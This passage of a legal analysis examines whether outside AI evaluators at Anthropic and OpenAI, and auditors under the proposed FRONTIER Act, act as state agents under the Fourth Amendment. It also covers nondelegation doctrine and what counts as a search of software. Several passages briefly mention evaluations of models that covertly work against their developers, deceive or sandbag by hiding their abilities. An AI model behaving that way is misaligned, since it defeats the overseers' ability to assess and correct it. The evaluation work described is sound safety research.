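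In *AI Systems as State Actors* (2019), Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz proposed that courts should sometimes treat companies that sell AI software to governments as state actors. They were concerned with software for decisions such as how much home care a disabled person receives. When such a system harms people, the agency may not understand it, and the vendor may claim that the Constitution does not bind private companies. In these cases the government uses AI on the public, whereas an evaluator examines an AI company on the government's behalf. Their argument therefore would not show that an AI developer becomes a state agent when CAISI tests its model.

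### Lab employees

An engineer at an AI company can open logs that no outsider has seen, so an agency may find a cooperative employee more useful than an evaluator. Suppose the engineer finds evidence of a dangerous test, copies it and sends it to the agency without being asked. This is close to *Burdeau*. The engineer may have broken a confidentiality agreement or committed a crime, but the Fourth Amendment does not prevent the agency from reading the file. Laws that protect whistleblowers from retaliation probably do not change this, because they encourage reports in general without specifying what anyone should search. If the agency regularly paid the engineer for each useful file, the case would look more like *Walther*.

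If the agency replies by asking the engineer to copy another folder, the engineer probably becomes a state agent. In *United States v. Ziegler* (2007), the FBI contacted a company's computer staff about an employee suspected of viewing child abuse images. Two staff members got a key to his office at night and copied his hard drive. They and the FBI agent disagreed about whether he had told them to do it, but the Ninth Circuit treated the two as government agents. The evidence was still admissible because the company could consent to a search of its own computer and had done so. An engineer acting without management's knowledge would not clearly have authority to give that consent.

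An employee can also tell the government about things seen in the normal course of work. In *Hoffa v. United States* (1966), the Supreme Court held that a man who spoke freely in front of a government informant had no Fourth Amendment claim, because he had misjudged whom to trust. But in *Gouled v. United States* (1921), a soldier working for Army intelligence officers paid a friendly visit to a business acquaintance's office and took papers while the acquaintance was out of the room. The Court held the search unlawful even though he had entered with permission. An engineer who describes a meeting to an agency is probably in the position of Hoffa's informant, while one who searches a restricted archive for the agency is closer to the soldier.

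Companies that fear prosecution often investigate themselves, and prosecutors sometimes influence those investigations. In *United States v. Stein* (2008), prosecutors were investigating the accounting firm KPMG over tax shelters. KPMG had usually paid its employees' legal fees, but Justice Department policy counted such payments against a company trying to avoid charges. Under pressure from prosecutors, KPMG capped the fees, made them depend on cooperation with the government, and stopped paying them once an employee was charged. The Second Circuit held that the government was responsible for the firm's decision and had violated the employees' right to counsel. It upheld the dismissal of charges against thirteen people.

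In *United States v. Connolly* (2019), a trial court in New York found that the government had in effect outsourced its investigation of interest-rate rigging to Deutsche Bank and the bank's lawyers. Officials told the lawyers whom to interview and sometimes how to conduct the interviews. The bank would have fired Gavin Black, a trader, for refusing to answer, so the court treated his statements as compelled by the government. It still denied his motion because it found that prosecutors had not used those statements against him. An appeals court overturned his conviction in 2022 for unrelated reasons.

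*Stein* concerned the right to counsel and *Connolly* concerned compelled testimony, not unreasonable searches, and *Connolly* is a trial court's decision that binds no other court. Both are still a warning to an agency that wants a developer to investigate itself. If officials gave the developer a list of engineers to question and expected it to dismiss anyone who refused, they could jeopardize a later prosecution of those engineers. An agency that only accepted the developer's own findings would face less risk.

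### METR inside Anthropic

METR's arrangement at Anthropic is less like a government inspection than it looks. METR's six staff have desks, company computers and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on similar risks. Legally privileged material, customer data and details of model architecture are off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic worries about architectural details leaking because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it generally tries to share them after internal approval when the need is strong. METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see the team's work.

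Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. These are the best terms in a three-tier system. Reuters reports that evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower work and need approval to publish.

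Even under the best terms, the first report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omitted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted this evidence, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR described Anthropic's right to redact as covering any non-public information in the post, which sounds broader than the narrow categories Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see the gaps.

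Anthropic compares the scheme to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The most important legal difference is that a bank examiner works for a regulator with statutory powers, while METR's team has access because Anthropic granted it. METR's team also mainly produces a public report.

A lawyer arguing that METR is a state agent would probably cite the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and six AI companies signed this voluntary agreement in September 2026, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The accord commits the companies to using an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions it when announcing METR's access. The government has therefore publicly encouraged this kind of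 examination, and encouragement is relevant under *Skinner*.

The accord has few of the other features that mattered in *Skinner*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that it creates no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Evaluators report to an independent committee of the company's board, and the accord is not a law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for embedded evaluators on September 12, before the accord existed. Companies and evaluators have since bargained hard over the terms, whereas the railroads in *Skinner* were not allowed to bargain away their power to test. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that ideas under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators as they worked and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once.

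On these facts, METR is probably not a state agent at Anthropic. That could change if officials began choosing METR's questions, arranged to receive its unredacted findings, or made government contracts depend on METR's access. Even then, Anthropic would have difficulty objecting to a search it invited. An employee whose private messages METR had read might have better grounds to object, though company policies often warn staff to expect little privacy on work systems.

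### OpenAI's four assessors and the dismissals

OpenAI kept tighter control over access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the company's November agreements with four outside organisations as a pilot. The organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The blogger thezvi quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce details its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

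| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internals to monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Look for unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards successful actions | Covers one run; a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring still needs agreement |
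| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |

Transluce takes no payment for the work, although OpenAI supplies computing power, equipment and a workspace. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce's complete findings will go to the safety committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to the company. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

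The limits on talking to staff drew the most criticism. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them without prior approval. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that assessors could not see OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*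 (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI so much say over what its assessors examine.

These complaints about independence from OpenAI do not suggest that the evaluators depend on the government. The more OpenAI controls the questions, the harder it is to show that an agency controls them. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord, so one could also argue here that the government encouraged them, but that argument is no stronger than it is for Anthropic. Goodfire is the least likely of the four to be a state agent, because its work mainly helps OpenAI's researchers improve their models.

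The restrictions on staff conversations came soon after a dispute over how OpenAI employees had dealt with METR. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

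The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. According to thezvi, all three had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation. thezvi also quotes Balesni recalling that outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week. Balesni had asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access. The public accounts do not establish exactly what information the researchers shared or which policy it broke.

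Neither account suggests that a government agency asked the researchers for information. If they shared too much, that was a matter between them and their employer. If an agency had secretly asked Korbak to collect documents for it, his regular contact with METR would not have made the collection a private act.

### An assessor who passes findings to an agency

If one of these assessors decides that a finding is too serious to keep quiet and takes it to CAISSI, the assessor's earlier work remains private action, as in *Burdeau*, and CAISSI can look at what the assessor saw. But if the assessor hands over a whole drive after reading only ten files, *Jacobsen* and *Ackerman* suggest that officials should not assume they can open the rest.

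An assessor who voluntarily gives information to an agency could still be in breach of contract, even when the Fourth Amendment does not stop the agency from using it. The sample terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) forbid outside testers from disclosing confidential information, including the outputs of unreleased models. One of the contracts allows disclosures required by a law or court order, as long as the tester tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. That exception would not cover a voluntary disclosure, so OpenAI might have a claim against the assessor.

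If CAISSI then asks the assessor to go back and copy the remaining files, that search is probably a government search. A court might treat the whole visit as a government search if the assessor had agreed before entering the building to send CAISSI anything interesting, and CAISSI had encouraged the plan. OpenAI's consent might not make the search lawful, because OpenAI had agreed to admit a private researcher and did not know about the arrangement. An assessor with separate work for a government should keep written records of who asked for each test and why.

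### A contractor hired by CAISSI

A contractor is the clearest case, because CAISSI directs its work. It is almost certainly a state agent when it enters the developer's systems, and its nonprofit status or use of its own testing methods would make little difference. The hypothetical evaluator is probably a state agent too, even if it works for free, because it went to the developer's offices at the agency's request and will report to the agency.

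The contractor's visit is still lawful if the developer consented, but the contractor has to stay within the limits of that consent, just as CAISSI's own staff would. Using a public model through an ordinary account may not count as a search, whoever pays for the subscription.

### What agent status changes

The best-known consequence is that courts may exclude evidence from an unreasonable search. A developer facing criminal charges could ask a judge to exclude logs that a state agent had copied without a warrant or consent. But only someone whose own rights the search violated can ask for this, and judges often admit evidence when officials reasonably believed they were following the law. Ackerman won his argument about the children's centre but later failed to suppress the images on the second ground, as did Maher. A developer could easily lose the same way in a first case about an AI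 evaluator, because officials would have so little precedent to guide them.

Exclusion is also mainly a rule for criminal trials. In *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984), the Supreme Court generally refused to apply it to deportation hearings, which are civil. An agency that wanted to fine a developer or delay a model's release might be able to use evidence that a prosecutor could not. The developer could still argue for exclusion, because agencies and courts have not treated all civil penalties alike.

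A developer could also sue. Federal law allows suits against people who violate constitutional rights while acting for a state government, including private people who act jointly with state officials. An evaluator working for California would have to consider that risk, though it might be able to claim qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law. In *Filarsky v. Delia* (2012), the Supreme Court held that this immunity was available to a private lawyer whom a city had hired to help investigate a firefighter suspected of abusing sick leave.

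Suing federal evaluators for damages is much harder than suing state ones. No general statute authorizes damages for constitutional violations by people acting for the federal government, and the Supreme Court has become very reluctant to allow them without one. In *Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko* (2001), it refused to let a prisoner bring such a claim against a private company that ran a halfway house for the Federal Bureau of Prisons. A developer that objected to a CAISI contractor would do better to ask a court to block the examination in advance.

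The limits on scope may matter most in everyday work, because an evaluator has to observe them during the examination. Suppose the developer in the invented case agrees to let the evaluator record activations and read operational logs, but the evaluator also opens a folder of users' conversations. The developer can complain that a private evaluator broke the contract. If the evaluator is a state agent, opening the folder may also be an unconstitutional search, and the agency that sent the evaluator would have to answer for that.

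## Private auditors licensed or required by law

METR is inside Anthropic by agreement, but the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the largest AI companies to hire private auditors and give them access to their systems. The bill applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a developer's duties grow with its size. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years. A "very large" one has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but points out that a company could spend far more than $10 billion before earning any revenue and so avoid the strictest duties.

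### The compliance auditor and the IVO

The bill would require every large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework", its plan for measuring and reducing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute, in certain ways, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Under section 4, an outside auditor would check each year whether the developer followed its framework. If the developer promised to run a test before each release, the auditor would check whether it did, but would not have to judge whether the test was adequate.

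Section 5 gives that job to an independent verification organization (IVO), which assesses whether the framework and the company's actual practices achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent IVOs could disagree widely about a model that speeds up drug research but also makes it easier to design a toxin.

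| | Compliance auditor (section 4) | IVO (section 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire one | Large and very large developers | Very large developers |
| Licence | None, but the auditor must have relevant expertise | From the Commerce Department |
| Frequency | Once a year | Continuing, with a report at least every six months |
| Security limits the developer may set | Restrictions on notes, copying and removal; review on its own premises | Reasonable rules, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information |
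| Who receives the report first | The developer | The developer and the government, at the same time |

The two access clauses are otherwise similar, and both cover materials, records, personnel, systems and any other information "reasonably necessary" for the work. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, which co-wrote the bill, describes an IVO's access as available "at any time", but the bill provides for "timely access upon request". Neither clause mentions weights, activations or users' conversations. An IVO that suspected a model of hiding its abilities could make a good case for permission to fine-tune it, since fine-tuning worked best in the sandbagging experiments. Taking a copy of the weights would be harder to justify.

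The government's access to the compliance audit is less clear. One provision entitles the Attorney General and the Commerce Department to see the report with the developer's redactions. Another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy. Together, they appear to give the department the full report and the Attorney General only the redacted one. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, asked the bill's sponsors to clarify some of the auditing provisions.

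### What an IVO would do

A firm seeking to become an IVO would apply to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The application would describe the firm's tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, any subcontractors, and how it would prescribe and check corrective action. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding every part of this plan adequate and the firm independent of the AI industry. In the sponsors' June 2026 draft, as Rep. Lori Trahan's office summarised it, CAISI would have issued the licences, and one IVO would have checked both compliance and adequacy for every large developer.

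The developer chooses its IVO from the licensed firms. The IVO decides how often to report, within the six-month limit, and sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to explain to the IVO what it will do about any recommendations, and the IVO has seven days to give its opinion of that response. If new evidence undermines an earlier finding, the IVO must send a supplemental report within seven days of reaching that conclusion. The developer can redact the public version but cannot edit the government's copy.

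The Under Secretary can also order an ad hoc assessment at any time to check earlier findings, see whether the developer has fixed a problem, or monitor a significant change in risk. In the hypothetical case, an agency worried about an unreleased model could use this power to send in the IVO, because section 5 covers models that a company uses only internally. The agency would have to tie its concern to one of the three purposes, which would be easier after an incident than with only a suspicion.

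An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary, but not the IVO, can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

Both the Under Secretary and the Attorney General may see the unredacted assessment report and its supporting materials on request. Those materials could include interview notes and log extracts, and the IVO and the developer must keep them for at least five years. The bill does not limit the purposes for which the Attorney General may request access.

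A very large developer that refused to give an IVO access would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately. Refusing one request for thirty days could cost $30 million, which a company of this size could afford, though a court might count each refused request as its own violation. The list of breaches that carry this penalty omits the duty to give supporting materials to the Attorney General, which may be a drafting mistake. The Attorney General could still seek a court order compelling the developer to comply, but as the bill stands, the developer could contest the demand in court without daily fines building up.

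The bill sets no fines for IVOs and shields them from most lawsuits. Nobody could sue an IVO over losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. The plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed the statute and the Under Secretary's rules would have a complete defence. This immunity does not seem to cover a developer's claim that an IVO leaked its trade secrets, because such a loss would not normally result from a catastrophe.

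### Where the bill stands

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, its lead sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By December 1, his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might proceed without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). Her version would add audits covering recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

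Trahan published an outline on November 19 but had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed lapses. The next House will have a Democratic majority, so Trahan's version has better prospects than the July text. Its clauses on access and licensing could differ from those in the July text.

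### Whether an IVO would be a state agent

If Congress passed the July text, a developer could argue that its IVO was a state agent, and would probably be right about much of the IVO's work. The developer could support the argument with several comparisons to *Skinner*.

Compulsion is the most obvious, since the developer must hire an IVO and give it access. The government could answer that the railroads in *Skinner* had to search their workers, whereas the bill does not force any firm to become an IVO or to ask for a particular file. But an IVO that takes the job has a legal duty to assess the developer and report on it, and the developer cannot lawfully refuse it access.

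The developer is free to choose its IVO and pays for the work. This weighs against treating the IVO's audits as government searches, because a contractor ordinarily works for whoever pays it. Still, the tests in *Skinner* counted as government searches even though private railroads were responsible for them, so payment is unlikely to decide the question.

Licensing alone adds little, since the nursing homes in *Blum* were also licensed. The Under Secretary's approval of an IVO's methods matters more, because it means an official agreed in advance to how the IVO will examine developers. The IVO would reply that it wrote the approved plan itself and applies it using its own professional judgement, much as the nursing homes' doctors used theirs.

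The reporting rules favour the developer's argument, since *Skinner* gave weight to the government's right to receive test results. Unlike the internet companies in *Rosenow*, an IVO must look for problems as well as report them. Neither the duty to make a referral within 72 hours nor the immunity would by itself turn an IVO into a state agent. The immunity protects IVOs from claims over catastrophes but not from claims over improper searches.

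Ad hoc assessments are the hardest part of the bill for the government to defend as private. The Under Secretary orders the assessment, sets its timing and purpose, and receives the result. An IVO carrying out such an order looks much like the contractor hired by CAISSI.

Financial auditing is the government's best counterexample. Public companies have had to hire outside auditors since the 1930s, and courts have not generally treated accounting firms as arms of the state. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court described the auditor as a "public watchdog" and let the IRS obtain its working papers. But the case concerned a demand for papers the auditor already had, so it does not settle whether an auditor's own examination of a client can be a government search. Accountants also do not normally send the government each report and give it the right to inspect all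 the supporting material.

An IVO is therefore almost certainly a state agent during an ad hoc assessment and probably one during its routine work. The section 4 auditor has a better claim to be private, because it needs no licence, delivers its report to the developer, and takes no orders from the Under Secretary. But the law compels the audit, so a developer could still argue that the auditor is a state agent.

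If an IVO is a state agent, its demands must be reasonable under the Fourth Amendment as well as "reasonably necessary" under the statute. The rules for administrative inspections would determine whether the developer had enough chance to contest a request before the fines began. Employees may have separate objections. If a company threatened to dismiss an engineer unless they talked to the IVO, and the Attorney General later used the interview notes to prosecute that engineer, the defence would cite *Connolly*.

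### How much power a private body may hold

A developer could also challenge the bill under the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits Congress's ability to give government power to private firms. The classic case is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Congress had let the largest coal producers and a majority of miners agree on hours and wages that then bound the whole industry. The Supreme Court struck this down, partly because the producers were setting rules for their own competitors.

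Private bodies may still help an agency if the agency stays in charge. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the Federal Communications Commission's reliance on a private administrator's recommendations in running a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. It did so because the commission kept the final "decision-making authority", according to a later appeals court opinion published by the State Bar of Michigan.

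Enforcement is harder to delegate. FINRA, a private body, regulates US stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA* (2024), FINRA had tried to expel a brokerage through a fast-track process, which would have put the firm out of business before the SEC could review the decision. A federal appeals court in Washington held that the firm would probably win its claim that this was an unconstitutional delegation of government power, and barred FINRA from expelling it until the SEC had reviewed the case. The ruling was preliminary, and the court let FINRA's hearing continue.

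Appeals courts disagree about a similar body in horseracing. In 2020, Congress gave a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, power to write and enforce national rules for the sport. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the law down in 2022, and Congress then gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) more control over the Authority's rules. In 2024 the court accepted the Authority's rulemaking power but rejected its enforcement powers. The Supreme Court told the appeals courts to reconsider after *Consumers' Research*, and in June 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) reissued its ruling. The court objected that the Authority could investigate, issue subpoenas, conduct searches, impose fines and seek court orders "all without the FTC's say-so" (quoted in the racing newspaper TDN, *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Reverses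 District Court Decision on HISA*).

The Sixth Circuit had upheld the law in December 2025. According to Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update*, the law remained in effect in all but a few places after the Fifth Circuit's June ruling, and the Eighth Circuit had not yet ruled again. In July, the law firm FBT Gibbons expected the dispute to return to the Supreme Court (*Off to the Races*, 2026).

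An IVO would have much less power than the Authority. It could not write binding rules, issue subpoenas, impose fines or sue. If a developer refused it access, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general would have to decide whether to bring a case. A developer would have to respond to an IVO's recommendations, but section 5 does not expressly require it to adopt them. A delegation challenge to the July text looks weak even under the Fifth Circuit's approach.

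The challenge would be strongest against the access clause, because an IVO decides which records to request and no official has to approve a request before refusing it becomes punishable. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. If those rules made an IVO's recommendations binding automatically, a private firm could in effect order a developer to change or withhold a model. The Under Secretary could avoid most of this problem by reviewing each recommendation before it took effect.

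### When a private body is part of the government

Courts can treat a nominally private body as part of the government. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), an artist sued Amtrak, the passenger railway, for rejecting a political advertisement. The statute that created Amtrak said it was not a government agency, but the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment still applied to Amtrak because the government had created it by special law to pursue public aims and kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors.

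Accounting is the other main example. After Enron collapsed, Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect and discipline auditors, and called it a private nonprofit. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), both sides accepted that the board was part of the government for constitutional purposes, so the Supreme Court treated its members as federal officers, whom the president had to be able to control through the SEC. The Court held that Congress had protected them too strongly from removal.

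An IVO would almost certainly be private under *Lebron*, because its founders would create it under ordinary company law and the government would appoint none of its directors. The Fifth Circuit held in 2024 that even the horseracing authority's directors fell outside the constitutional rules for appointing federal officers (*Off to the Races*, 600 Camp legal blog, 2024). The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that courts should look at a body's powers and not its legal form, since otherwise Congress could escape the rules by setting up a company. Even on that view, an IVO's staff would probably not be officers, because they could not make binding decisions.

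A body can be private under *Lebron* and still carry out a government search because the legal tests differ. *Lebron* concerns who created the organisation and permanently controls it. The delegation cases concern the powers it holds and who can overrule it. *Skinner* concerns whether the government was responsible for a particular search. If federal law required the horseracing authority to search a stable, the owner could plausibly invoke the Fourth Amendment, even in a court that regarded the authority as a private company.

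The tests can also conflict. If an Under Secretary reviewed every IVO request and recommendation, the bill would have a strong defence against a delegation claim, but it would be easier for a developer to prove that the IVO's searches were the government's own. Congress would be sensible to accept that the searches may count as the government's and make the access clause meet the Fourth Amendment, because loosening supervision to make IVOs look private would invite the delegation claim.

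### Anthropic's draft bill and state laws

Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16, 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would not need a licence under the draft. The government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an order first and defend it afterwards. Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that would override some state laws because the wording was "not precise enough".

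Without licences, no official would approve an evaluator's methods in advance, so the evaluator would look less like a state agent. It could still count as one if the law compelled a developer to admit it and send its findings to the government, because those are two of the features that mattered in *Skinner*. The public and the developer would also lose a safeguard, because nobody could revoke a careless evaluator's licence.

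New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer publishes a summary, and no agency licenses the auditor. California's 2025 frontier-model law, SB 53, requires large developers to explain how they use outside assessors but, as enacted, did not require them to hire an auditor. Another 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify developers, who would gain some protection in lawsuits over injuries.

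The July text of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning third-party audits, transparency about catastrophic risk, or incident reporting. Trahan's office cites SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the kind of laws it means. Trahan's November outline would leave stricter state laws in force. That change could affect auditors as well as developers, because an auditor acting for a state is easier to sue for damages than a federal IVO would be.

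### When the audited company pays

Both kinds of auditor in the FRONTIER Act would be paid by the companies they examine. To limit this conflict of interest, Section 4 would bar auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and bar developers from making payment depend on the result. But a developer could still hire a different auditor the next year, which may make auditors cautious about criticising it.

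The bill leaves most of the detail on IVOs to the Under Secretary, who must write rules on conflicts of interest and require IVOs to disclose their funding. The Under Secretary must also determine that each IVO is independent of the AI industry. This requirement could be hard to apply, because only a few companies are likely to count as very large developers, and a specialist IVO might get most of its income from one of them.

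King expects competition to help, because IVOs with good records would attract clients. He argues that no developer would want an IVO that charged more or was known for being slow or incompetent. But developers who can choose their IVO could also avoid strict ones. King's other safeguard, the threat of losing a licence, is more convincing because it gives IVOs a strong reason to report problems. Under the bill, an IVO can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to lack adequate protection. It can keep the licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the problem remained because the developer did not act.

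The threat works only if someone discovers the IVO's mistake. Catastrophes are rare, so a lax IVO might approve inadequate safeguards for years without visible consequences. The Under Secretary could use ad hoc assessments to have a second IVO repeat the first one's work, and would probably need to do this regularly for the threat to be credible. The bill also requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report each year on IVOs' independence.

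Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". The immunity clause makes this harder because it blocks most of the lawsuits victims could use to hold an IVO to account. Defenders of the clause could reply that few firms would agree to assess a frontier model if one mistake might cost them billions of dollars. Fathom also wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a risk becomes imminent.

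Congress could instead have the Under Secretary assign each developer an IVO and pay it from a levy on the industry. The bill already charges large developers a registration fee, so adding a levy would not be a large change. After Enron, Congress took a milder approach with accountants. It created the oversight board and banned accountants from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, but it let those companies keep paying their auditors. Assigning IVOs and paying them from a levy would do more to protect them from pressure by developers. It would also end the developer's role in choosing and paying its IVO, which best supports treating the IVO as private.

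## What counts as a search of software

If an IVO or a hired contractor is a state agent, the government is responsible for its searches and seizures. Anything else that the agent or an official does needs no warrant or consent under the Fourth Amendment. Because consent can make a search lawful, the definition of a search matters most when a developer has refused access or an examiner has gone further than the developer agreed. The closest guidance comes from cases about cars, shops, factories and copied hard drives.

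### Property and privacy

Intruding on someone's property to obtain information is one kind of search. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), officers attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's Jeep and followed it for 28 days. According to FindLaw's summary, this was a search because the officers physically intruded on the car, one of the "effects" that the Fourth Amendment protects, to obtain information. Welty explains in *The Supreme Court on GPS Tracking* that a trespass is a search only when combined with an attempt to find something or obtain information.

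*Jones* is harder to apply to software, because an official can query a model or copy a file from another city without touching anything the developer owns. The Congressional Research Service (2012) noted that the decision gives little guidance where the government does not need to install a device. In *Ackerman*, the case about AOL's email scanning, the Tenth Circuit suggested that opening someone's private email could count as a trespass even though nobody touches any paper.

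A search can also take place without trespass. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), FBI agents recorded a man's calls through a microphone on the outside of a public telephone booth. They never entered the booth, but the Supreme Court held that they had conducted a search because he could reasonably expect his calls to be private. Under the current rule, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* describes it, a person must actually expect privacy and society must recognise that expectation as reasonable.

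The latest major decision is the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union had obtained from Google the locations of phones near the building. Six of the nine justices agreed that this was a search. The government argued that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search, but the majority replied that the Fourth Amendment applies regardless of how much information officials obtain or how sensitive it is. What they find does not matter either. An agency that broke into a developer's systems to test a model could not defend itself by showing that it had asked only ten questions and learned nothing.

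Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but would have relied on property rights. He thought the location data belonged to the user, who could edit it, delete it and keep others out. He also listed state laws that treat computer data as property, including a Virginia law under which unauthorised copying can be "computer trespass". If a majority adopted his approach, a developer could simply argue that its weights are its effects. For now, it would probably have to make a privacy argument too.

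### What a company can keep private

Businesses can invoke the Fourth Amendment, although the Supreme Court has said that corporations cannot claim the same privacy as individuals. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the owner of a locked warehouse was convicted for refusing to let a fire inspector in without a warrant. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the Amendment protects the parts of a business that are closed to the public. The Court has since allowed warrantless inspections of some industries, but those inspections are still searches.

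*Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986) is less helpful to companies. Dow had refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspect its 2,000-acre Michigan plant a second time, so the agency hired a commercial photographer to fly over it. Dow argued that a competitor who took such photographs would be stealing trade secrets. The Court held, five to four, that the flight was not a search. The photographer had used a commercially available camera from public airspace, and trade secret law did not define the limits of the Fourth Amendment. The Court accepted that Dow could expect privacy inside its buildings. It left open whether the government would need a warrant for more advanced equipment not generally available to the public, such as satellite technology.

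After *Dow*, a developer claiming that a search took place has to show that the agency looked somewhere the developer had closed off, not merely that it learned something valuable. A chatbot that anyone can use is more like the open areas of Dow's plant, while the servers that hold an unreleased model are more like its buildings.

### Questions put to a model

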